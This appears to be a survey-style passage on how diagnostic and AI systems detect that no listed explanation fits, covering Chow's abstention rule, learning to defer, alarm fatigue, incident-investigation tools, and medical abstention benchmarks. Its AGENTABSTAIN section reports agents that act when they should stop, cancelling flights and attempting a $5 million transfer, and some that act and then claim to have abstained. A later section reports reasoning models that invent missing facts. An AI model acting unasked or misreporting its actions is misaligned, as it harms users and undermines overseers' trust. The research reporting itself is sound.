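Many systems retrieve a shortlist and then rank it. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes one that matches a patient's symptoms and signs to a list of diseases, which a language model then reorders. For 30 percent of patients, the correct disease was not among the top 30. The language model helped a lot with metabolic diseases but did much worse on collections of published case reports. Overall, the system ranked the correct disease first about as often with the language model (35.3 percent of cases) as without it (36.3 percent).

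*RareLens* (2026) reports better results on 8,567 cases. The system ranked the correct disease in its top five for 79.6 percent of cases at the first visit, and for 96.1 percent once laboratory and imaging results were available. It ranked the correct disease first in 15.3 percent of the cases that at least ten of the eleven comparison models got wrong. A specialised system can thus find some diagnoses that nearly all the others miss, although it still failed on most of those cases.

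Results on well-described cases may not carry over to hospitals. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested language models on the records of 145 hospital patients and found that the models did poorly at listing possible rare diseases. It argues that earlier tests used tidy case studies without the complications of real care. Models may also fail to consider rare diseases when they should. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) found that even advanced models could not distinguish common from rare diseases, so its system classifies a case as common or rare before looking for a diagnosis. A wrong classification would presumably make the system search the wrong set of diseases.

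### Asking a person to demonstrate what is missing

The robot arm described earlier could detect that a push concerned something it could not represent, but could not learn what it was. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) added that ability, building on *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). If β is below a threshold, the robot asks the person to demonstrate the missing feature.

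To teach the robot about distance from a laptop, a person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions. The robot assumes only that the feature gets weaker along the way, so the person does not have to put a number on any position. A path through 10 positions gives 45 pairs in which the earlier position should score higher. A small neural network learns a function that orders these pairs correctly. The robot adds the function to its list of features with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push and learns from it.

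With an expert teacher, four such paths were enough to teach the robot simple features, such as distance from a table or laptop. A feature for staying out of the space between two objects needed more paths, and the robot learned only its general shape. Inexperienced people using an online simulator could also teach useful features, but it was less clear that these features helped the robot learn whole tasks.

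The robot asks only if it notices that something is missing, and it may not notice when a known feature happens to fit. In the earlier study of demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues found that extra demonstrations could make a robot more certain of such a mistake. For example, it could become more certain that a person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop when they actually wanted it kept away from their body.

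*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but people neglect it while demonstrating. If the distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, people may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot tells them which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In an experiment with 12 people, the robot's model of what they wanted improved only when the robot named the feature. The model got slightly worse when the robot asked without explanation or first showed what it had learned.

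The robot in this experiment always named the right feature, so the result supports the way of asking but does not test how well the robot detects the neglected feature. The method also needs a list of candidate features that already includes the neglected one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses a similar approach when people compare possible behaviours, makes the same assumption, so neither method could learn about a feature that nobody had listed.

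### More candidates and more accidental fits

One objection to all these methods is that a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong explanation that fits by accident. If each wrong explanation has a 1 percent chance of fitting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fits is about 10 percent for a list with 10 wrong explanations and 63 percent for a list with 100.

A revised program can predict worse even when it fits the completed experiments better. Unsatz describes an ecology world in which DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its program and reduced the error on the experiments it had run by 76 percent, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. In the revised program, a population above a certain size grew without limit, and no population in the experiments had reached that size. In 235 of the paper's 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final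 program predicted worse than an earlier one, although this rarely turned a solved world into a failure.

Considering more explanations does much less harm when new evidence decides between them. In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, a program that fitted 422 theories per system from a fixed library found the correct one 77 percent of the time. The joint method fitted only 46 and succeeded more often. Raising the number of proposed edits per round from 16 to 64 lowered the joint method's success by just one point, because each proposal came with an experiment that could show it was wrong. Without the step in which HypAgent examines conditions and rival causes, its unsupported claims rose by 58.5 percent and its F1 fell by 0.34. In the hospital simulation, the residents who considered the most diagnoses but tested few of them did not solve the problem.

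If a rash made the invented patient's doctor think of D, the same rash is weak confirmation of D. A better test would look for something that D predicts but A, B and C do not, or for something that should be absent if D is right.

*MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does both. The agent looked for flaws in a machine-learning model that predicts the energy of groups of atoms. In one set of 36 cases, five had large errors, all involving an oxygen-containing molecule and either nickel or cobalt. The agent suspected that the model's training data had mixed two ways of calculating energy, one of which applied only when certain metals were combined with oxygen or fluorine. Oxygen or magnetism could also have caused the errors.

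Before running further tests, the agent recorded its predictions. It expected the error to appear also with six metals it had not yet examined, and with fluorine but not sulphur, and it expected no error outside the suspected combinations. The error appeared in 27 of the 40 suspected combinations and in none of the 72 others. It also appeared with two non-magnetic metals, which counts against magnetism as the cause. Other researchers had already reported this flaw, and the language model may have read about it during training. The case is therefore better evidence of the agent's ability to test a hypothesis than of its ability to think of a new one.

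*Stateful Discovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes an agent that makes such checks routinely. It pairs each main hypothesis with alternatives and with checks for errors in the data, and it records a predicted result before each analysis. A result that differs from the prediction can start a new line of investigation. A judge model chose this agent's conclusions over those of the closest competitor on 31 of 40 real datasets.

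## Abstaining and handing the case over

A system can ask good questions, produce new hypotheses, and still have no explanation that fits. For the invented patient, it then has to choose between answering with its best guess, A, and handing the case to a specialist. Handing it over takes the specialist's time and delays treatment, so it makes sense only when answering would probably be worse.

### Chow's rule

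The standard rule for this choice comes from papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The system should hand over when

P(error) > (cost of handing over) / (cost of an error),

where P(error) is the probability that its best answer is wrong. The rule compares two costs. Answering costs P(error) × (cost of an error) on average, and handing over costs a fixed amount.

Suppose handing over the invented patient costs 3 and a wrong diagnosis costs 20. The threshold is 3/20, or 0.15.

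| List | Probability that A is wrong | Average cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.11 | 2.3 | Answer A |
| A, B, C and "something else" | 0.61 | 12.2 | Hand over |

The findings and penalties are the same in both rows. With a closed list, a system using Chow's rule hands over patients who could equally well have A or B, but it can miss patients whom no listed diagnosis fits. With the catch-all hypothesis, "something else" is the most probable entry, but nobody can treat a patient for it, so A is still the best available answer.

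*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. Even if the findings were thirty times less likely under "something else" than assumed, the probability that A is wrong would still be just above 0.15, and the system would hand the case over.

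*Removable Defects* (2026) says the threshold should fall as the penalty for a wrong diagnosis rises. If the penalty were 50, the threshold would fall to 0.06, and the system would hand over even with the closed list. If it were only 4, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and the system would answer A even with the catch-all. The penalty for handing over can also differ from case to case. For example, a specialist may be harder to reach at night. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows for this.

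*Removable Defects* cites a proof that when a system is limited in what it can represent, a cutoff on its own confidence is not the best way to decide when to abstain, so a separate detector is needed. The sequential test described earlier is one candidate for detecting missing explanations, because it measures how badly the whole list fits.

### Whether the reviewer would do better

Chow's rule does not account for whether the person who receives the case can solve it. *Learning to defer* adds an estimate of when that person would be right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated making predictions and deciding when to defer as one learning problem. If deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the human's chance of being right on this case exceeds the model's confidence in its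 own answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that a human can beat even an ideal model by having information the model lacks.

With the losses above, deferring has an expected loss of 3 plus 20 times the chance that the reviewer is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than 15 percentage points. With the catch-all on the list, the system has a 39 percent chance of being right about A, so the reviewer needs more than 54 percent. A colleague who also considered only A, B and C could not reach that level even with perfect tests for all three, because those diagnoses have a combined probability of 44 percent, so the case has to go to someone who can think of other diseases.

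It may be hard to predict which reviewer is best suited to a case of a rare disease, because a deferral rule learns reviewers' strengths from past cases, and there will be few or no past cases of that disease.

Handing over the whole decision can also waste what the system knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine and the expert each have a different piece of information. Each alone is right half the time, while a predictor that combines both pieces is always right. This happens, for instance, if a patient needs treatment only when two test results disagree, and the machine and the expert have each seen one result. If the machine hands over the case, the expert needs the machine's result as well to do better than chance.

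### Sixty-five alarms, sixteen of them real

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a disease that is not on the system's list. A detector catches 80 percent of these and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the others.

| | Disease not listed | Disease listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25 percent, are real. If unlisted diseases were ten times rarer, only about 3 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real. Computer security has long had this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that a false-alarm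 rate of 1 percent means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions, but 10,000 in a million.

Flagging cases for review can be worthwhile even when most of the flags are false. At a cost of 3 each, reviewing all 65 cases costs 195. If the system would have misdiagnosed the 16 patients with unlisted diseases, solving all of their cases avoids errors that would cost 320. The benefit of using the detector therefore exceeds the cost of review if reviewers solve more than 61 percent of those 16 cases and make no new mistakes on the other 49.

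### What false alarms do to reviewers

Reviewers may not keep up that standard. Designers often set alarm thresholds low to miss as little as possible. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, people who keep getting false alarms trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

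Hospitals have plenty of experience with false alarms. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* gives a false-positive rate of 80 to 99 percent for clinical alarms, and reports that many intensive care units silence or disable the sound of their bedside monitors. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared default alarm thresholds with thresholds adjusted to the patient in an experiment with 30 care providers. The adjusted thresholds produced fewer alarms, and the care providers responded at a higher rate. Participants who perceived a higher workload tended to have lower response rates (correlation −0.54).

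False alarms can cancel the benefit of a detector that misses nothing. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* followed about 3,000 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Both AI systems detected every growth, but only the one with the lower false-positive rate, 0.6 percent, significantly improved the doctors' detection rate. False alarms probably explain the difference, though the systems may have differed in other ways too.

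Escalating more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a guard program that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Every case tires the reviewer and encourages automatic approval, so the safest approach is to escalate only some cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) applies this to learning to defer by treating the human's accuracy as changing with fatigue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment in which, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, sending selected cases to reviewers caught about 15 percent more real problems than spreading the same oversight over everything.

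But cutting the number of alarms has a drawback. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who checked matches proposed by face recognition software. Stricter settings reduced the software's errors, but the remaining false matches were harder for reviewers to spot. Reviewers could also catch many more errors from one algorithm than from another with a similar error rate, so testing the software alone would not have shown which algorithm worked better with human reviewers.

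### What to pass on

A bare alarm leaves the reviewer to start again from nothing. A useful escalation contains four things, shown here for the invented patient.

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| Findings left unexplained | The blood test was abnormal on six of seven days. |
| Hypotheses tried, and why each failed | A, B and C produce abnormal results on 30, 20 and 10 percent of days. Even with A, six or more abnormal days would occur in only about 4 weeks in 1,000. |
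| Missing data | Nobody has repeated the test on another machine or asked about travel and new medicines. |
| What is urgent | Treatment for A is due to start tomorrow and could harm a patient with a different disease. |

The order of information in an escalation matters because opening with "probably A" could mislead the specialist who receives it, as a wrong initial diagnosis misled physicians in the pulmonary embolism trial. The reasons for rejecting each hypothesis should be specific enough to check, because the system may have rejected the right one. For example, A might be correct if a machine misread the blood samples.

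### CoreSec and Diviner

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses a program called CoreSec to find the causes of network faults. In *The Abstention Protocol*, Gaikwad and Pandey (2026) explain why it needs to be able to abstain. At any time, between 0.3 and 1 percent of the links in such a network are malfunctioning, mostly for reasons unrelated to the incident under investigation. An earlier program added up weighted warning signals and always blamed the component with the highest total, even when the network was not at fault. Its false-positive rate was 18 to 22 percent.

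CoreSec instead runs five checks at once, each for one kind of cable or switch. Every source of data has a fixed role in a check:

- If a *requisite* source is out of date or fails its threshold, the check abstains immediately.
- All *required* sources must support the conclusion.
- A *sufficient* source can settle the check alone.
- An *optional* source can only add support.

The program repeats the checks for sixteen minutes as data arrive. If no explanation has enough evidence by then, it abstains. Gaikwad and Pandey argue that a confidence threshold would not have fixed the old program, because a single score cannot show whether evidence is missing or conflicting.

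Missing data account for about 60 percent of CoreSec's abstentions and conflicting signals for 39 percent. The remaining 1 percent are events that affect several clusters of machines or a whole data centre. When CoreSec abstains, it suspends automatic repairs and sends engineers a summary listing the sources with no recent data, the checks that abstained, the components with partial signs of trouble, and the time of each last update. Engineers told the developers that they prefer this to a confident wrong answer, which can take twenty minutes to disprove before they can start on the actual problem.

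Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, the false-positive rate fell below 1 percent. The abstention rate fell from 10 percent to 1.5 percent, almost entirely because the developers added data sources that filled gaps. The results may overstate CoreSec's accuracy, since the engineers who decided the true cause of each incident could see its answer. But wrongly triggered repairs also fell by 80 percent and related customer complaints by 40 percent, and biased labels would not explain those drops.

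An early version of CoreSec used health reports from neighbouring services, some of which drew indirectly on CoreSec's past conclusions. After CoreSec identified a switch as the cause of one incident, it treated those reports as new evidence against the same switch in the next, which sometimes hid unrelated faults for hours. A handover therefore needs to keep observations separate from the system's conclusions, or a later reader may count a guess as evidence.

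Meta's Diviner, a group of language-model agents that investigate failures in the company's services, keeps this separation. It marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to the observations behind that judgement (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, *Diviner*, 2026). It also distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed, so if a query for error messages times out, the absence of messages does not count against any hypothesis. A separate agent checks each proposed conclusion against the recorded evidence, and people decide what to repair. When time runs out, Diviner returns a partial assessment that lists the gaps and may recommend the next test.

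Diviner identified the exact cause in 45 percent of scored investigations and pointed in a useful direction in 60 percent, so a partial result can help even when the cause remains unknown. On average, evidence supported 80 percent of its claims, according to a language-model judge that experts audited. When teams used it, incidents took about 52 percent less time to go from detection to mitigation. The comparison was not randomised, so the assisted incidents may have been easier.

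### Agents that stop too late

An agent that can take actions as well as answer questions has to stop before it does something irreversible. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25 percent.

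The table gives the average and best scores of 17 models in eight scenarios.

| Reason to stop | When it becomes visible | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools cannot do the task | Before starting | 67% | 97% |
| A tool fails | During the task | 56% | 76% |
| A risk emerges | During the task | 55% | 74% |
| A needed detail is missing | Before starting | 51% | 69% |
| The request is ambiguous | Before starting | 39% | 53% |
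| The stakes are high | Before starting | 36% | 53% |
| The instructions conflict | Before starting | 33% | 69% |
| The evidence conflicts | During the task | 28% | 40% |

The hardest scenario was conflicting evidence, which is also the closest to a case where no listed explanation fits. In one such task, the agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing from it. The year was 2024 in the file's own data but 2025 in the official register.

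No model scored above 60 percent overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 59.4 percent. Gemini was better at completing tasks, while Claude was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly. On average, models completed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete and abstained from 59.1 percent of those they should not. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained better than their predecessors, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining, so more capable models will not necessarily be better at abstaining.

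The failures differed in how much harm they could do. In 17.8 percent of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but did not say it was abstaining, so nobody would have known the case needed attention. In 19.7 percent it went ahead. In 2.6 percent it acted and then told the user it had abstained. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million in a simulated bank and failed only because the account held too little money.

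Where the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74 percent of failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information, so noticing the problem was often not the difficulty. The language models in Li and colleagues' game had the same weakness. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that tests like this one measure whether an agent stops, but not what else it does outside its task in the meantime.

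### Where unexplained patients can go

Medicine has institutions for cases that nobody can explain. One is the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) in the United States, whose patients have typically spent years seeing specialists. *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations* describes how the UDN admits them. Clinicians and genetic counsellors review the patient's records, referral letters and laboratory data, summarise the case, and decide whether a full evaluation might help. The quality of the handover can therefore affect whether the patient is admitted.

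The UDN's *Quarterly Report Summer 2026* states that by June 30, 2026, the network had received 8,967 cases, evaluated 3,334 people in person or by video, and diagnosed 30 percent of those it evaluated. Sequencing all or much of the patient's genome produced 78.5 percent of the diagnoses. The network counts 1,093 diagnoses and 97 newly described conditions, so in most cases the missing explanation was probably a known disease. When a suspected gene is new, researchers can test it in fruit flies, worms or zebrafish. Between 2017 and mid-2023, they accepted 103 genes for such tests and found evidence of an effect for 54.

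Other programmes report different rates, partly because they admit different patients. *The undiagnosed rare disease clinic program of Indiana University School of Medicine* reports that the clinic solved 19 of its first 100 cases and possibly solved another six. *Report on the rare disease consortium Japan inaugural symposium* gives a rate above 40 percent for nearly 7,000 families in Japan's national programme, as of July 2023. Even at the highest of these rates, more than half of the cases may remain unexplained.

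Those cases are worth reopening, because a genetic variant with no known link to disease a few years ago may have one now. The European project Solve-RD reanalysed data from 6,004 families and helped to diagnose more than 500 patients, according to *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases*. OpenAI describes a study published in June 2026 in which its o3 Deep Research model searched for explanations in 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. After expert review and further tests, physicians confirmed diagnoses in 18 of them, or 4.8 percent. The model took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), so repeating the search as knowledge grows may be practical. In October 2026, the European rare-disease project JARDIN (2026) brought together more than 30 experts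 from 11 countries to reanalyse unsolved cases, as a step towards a European programme.

Many patients never reach such a programme because no doctor refers them. JMIR (2026) describes ThinkRare, an algorithm that looks for patients who should have genetic testing but are "bouncing around" the health system. It has led to 21 new diagnoses so far.

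## Testing whether a system knows that nothing fits

Most tests of medical AI guarantee that one of the listed options is right, so they cannot show what a system does when none is. They also no longer separate the best models. MedQA, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard is 96.5 percent, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. To test how systems respond when the right explanation is missing, researchers have removed the right option, asked questions that have no answer, or written problems in which the familiar answer is wrong.

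### Removing the right option

An early test, *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), gave models questions with only wrong options and scored how often they pointed this out or supplied the right answer. Larger models did better. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them, and all six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68 than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell least, from 93 to 84 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell most, from 81 to 43 percent.

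In that design, a model that always chose the new option would score 100 percent on the altered questions. Some models overuse such options. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes adding "Cannot be determined" to questions that all listed a right answer. One version of a small model chose it for 87 percent of the questions in a science benchmark. A good test therefore also needs unaltered questions that give the model the option to abstain.

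Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used both kinds of question. They took 500 MedQA questions and deleted the right option from 250 of them. They did the same with 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. The models saw the two kinds in random order, with instructions to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate.

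A second part of the study used open-ended questions, including 861 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. Another 191 were adversarial questions that physicians designed to draw models into unsafe advice. In this part, a model made an error if it committed to an answer when it should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty, escalated or refused.

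The table gives the percentage of such errors with a basic prompt and then with a safety prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident in one option. For open-ended questions, it told them to recommend immediate care if the case might be urgent, and to say if they lacked the information to give safe advice.

| Model | MedQA, right option removed | AfriMed-QA, right option removed | Adversarial questions | HealthBench |
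|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 68 → 47 | 74 → 54 | 21 → 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 82 → 66 | 59 → 51 | 25 → 19 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 73 → 34 | 90 → 76 | 24 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 77 → 62 | 34 → 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 74 → 48 | 91 → 82 | 45 → 38 |

With the basic prompt, models chose a wrong option on 55 to 81 percent of the altered MedQA questions. The safety prompt helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions but lost accuracy on the intact ones, where the other four models lost only about 1 percentage point. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst model when the right option was missing and the best on adversarial questions, so a model's score on one kind of test is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

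On HealthBench, models did worst on vague questions with no sign of danger, answering 73 to 96 percent of them without asking for the missing details. On vague questions that might be urgent, the error rate was 5 to 36 percent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing information. The scoring may explain part of the gap. A standard warning to seek care could satisfy the criterion for urgent questions, while the criterion for low-risk questions required the model to ask something.

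GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the open-ended answers, and both were also among the models tested. The published results use GPT-5.4's grades, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest error rate on HealthBench. The two judges agreed fairly well about which answers were premature (0.685, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they could both make the same mistakes. The multiple-choice results do not have this problem, since a program can check whether a model chose an option.

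In the earlier study, the clinician did not confirm 32 of the 100 altered questions, so deleting the right answer may often leave another defensible one. Handler and colleagues do not describe a similar check. If 32 percent of their altered MedQA questions still had a defensible option, and the models chose an option on all of these, the error rate on the remaining questions would be 34 to 72 percent instead of 55 to 81, which is lower but still serious.

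### Not knowing the answer, or not noticing that it is gone

The problem persists in newer models. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models on 194 questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the right option and one with a fourth wrong option in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering". Removing the right option raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 36 to 47 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, from 63 to 74 percent for ChatGPT Astra, and from 0.2 to 2.1 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

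One model abstained on 74 percent of the altered questions, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the missing answer. The questions were also hard. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, and its scores imply that it chose the right option only about 58 percent of the time when it was listed. A model that does not know a finding cannot notice that it is missing from the options, so abstaining on both versions of a question may be sensible. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

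In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) separated the two causes by first giving models 1,118 intact mathematics questions several times. They then removed the right option and looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly every time, which showed that it could solve them. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10 percent of these, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19 percent and GPT-4.1 nano on 46 percent. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent in mathematics.

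Kim and Jung also told the models how they would be scored. A right answer earned 4 points, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Changing the penalty made almost no difference, but this does not count heavily against the models, because a model that has worked out the solution and cannot find it in the list should abstain under all three penalties. Answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 11, 20 or 33 percent, respectively. The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31 percent of the questions it could solve when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and on 9 percent when the prompt also included a statement that every option might be wrong.

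How often a model declines to answer also depends on the subject. According to *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of eleven models at declining questions whose correct answers had been removed. It still answered 17 percent of them on a reading benchmark and 54 percent on a medical one. In the Arctic test, the same model chose a wrong option about 90 percent of the time.

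### Questions that have no answer

If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They describe six reasons to abstain:

- Nobody knows the answer.
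- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a needed fact.
- The question does not make clear what the person wants.

The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting all but the last sentence of an ordinary problem. Most of the benchmark therefore covers missing facts and unclear requests. Questions with a false assumption are closer to cases where no listed explanation fits, because the model has to reject the question's premise.

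Models answered in free text, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each answer counted as abstaining. Its judgements were right for 88 percent of a sample that people had labelled. The judge's instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, include the label for whether the model should have abstained. This could bias the judge towards the expected answer in borderline cases.

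None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. They were nearly perfect on one set that nobody can answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient information. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24 percent lower on average in two models trained to reason at length than in the models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing fact.

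Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is responsible, because it rewards correct final answers and seldom includes questions that have no correct answer. In a separate series of models, abstention also dropped after the training stage that rewarded checkable answers.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results on other tests are mixed. *CLEAR* (2026), which replaced the right answer to medical questions with "None of the Above", reports that step-by-step reasoning improved abstention in most of the 17 models tested. The two reasoning models in the study by Bedi and colleagues also lost the least accuracy. But Feng and colleagues found that reasoning made models commit much too early when findings arrived one at a time. All eight models in the Arctic test used high reasoning effort, yet their abstention rates on altered questions ranged from 1.5 to 74 percent, so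 reasoning alone evidently doesn't determine how a model handles a missing answer.

### Problems that make the familiar answer wrong

The *Einstellung effect* is the tendency to apply a familiar solution when the situation calls for a different one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 medical questions written to provoke this effect. In one question, a patient taking blood thinners has become less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a head scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so the right choice is to gather more information. The researchers used only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate, so that the test would not measure obscure knowledge.

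Five physicians averaged 66 percent. The best models of late 2024 and early 2025 scored about 50 percent (52 for DeepSeek-R1, 50 for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 48 for o1). The models also tended to repeat a wrong answer when the researchers asked again with trivial changes, so the consistency of a model's answers overstated its reliability.

A year later, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) used the same test on newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 percent, and its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 55 percent and consistently wrong on 25 percent. The models had clearly improved, but the comparison included only five physicians.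 The questions were also publicly available, so some models may have seen them in training.

mARC-QA tests whether a system can give up a familiar idea, which is necessary for noticing a missing explanation but not sufficient. One of the options is always right. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, so a model might also gain points just by choosing that option whenever it appears.

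### What the scores measure

*Abstention recall* is how often a system abstains when it should. *Abstention precision* is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. A test also needs to report accuracy on answerable cases, because a system can reach perfect recall by never answering. Definitions vary between papers. Wilcox and colleagues, for instance, also count wrong answers to intact questions against recall, so their figures are not comparable with AbstentionBench's.

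Suppose a test has 250 intact and 250 altered questions. One system always answers and is right on 96 percent of the intact ones. Another always abstains. A third abstains selectively, on 175 of the altered questions and 15 of the intact ones. It gets 225 of the intact questions right and 10 wrong. As in the earlier example of the invented patient, the penalty is 20 for a wrong answer and 3 for handing over a case. The last column shows the same systems in a clinic where only 2 percent of patients have an unlisted disease, assuming that specialists solve every case they receive.

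| System | Accuracy on intact questions | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Average cost per case in the test | Average cost per case in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 96% | 0% | Undefined | 10.40 | 1.18 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Abstains selectively | 90% | 70% | 92% | 4.54 | 1.12 |

Always abstaining gets the lowest penalty in the test and by far the highest in the clinic. Half of the test questions have no right option, which makes abstaining look much more useful than it would be in practice. The selective system's abstentions would also be less precise in the clinic, where only about 19 percent would concern an unlisted disease. A simple safeguard is to subtract the abstention rate on intact questions from the rate on altered ones. This difference does not depend on how many altered questions the test contains. It is zero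 for both systems that ignore the question and 64 percentage points for the selective one.

All of these scores describe a system at one setting. A *risk–coverage curve* shows how it would perform at every setting. The tester ranks the cases by the system's confidence and calculates what the error rate would be if it answered only the most confident 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. Coverage is the share of cases answered, and risk is the error rate among them. A system might be wrong on 4 percent of cases at half coverage, 15 percent at four-fifths coverage and 30 percent when it answers everything. If its confidence were uninformative, the error rate would be about 30 percent at every level of coverage. Missing explanations can raise the error rate among the most confident answers, where it matters most, because a system that wrongly gives diagnosis A a probability of 89 percent will rank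 that case near the top. The curve doesn't show whether the system would stop answering at a sensible point.

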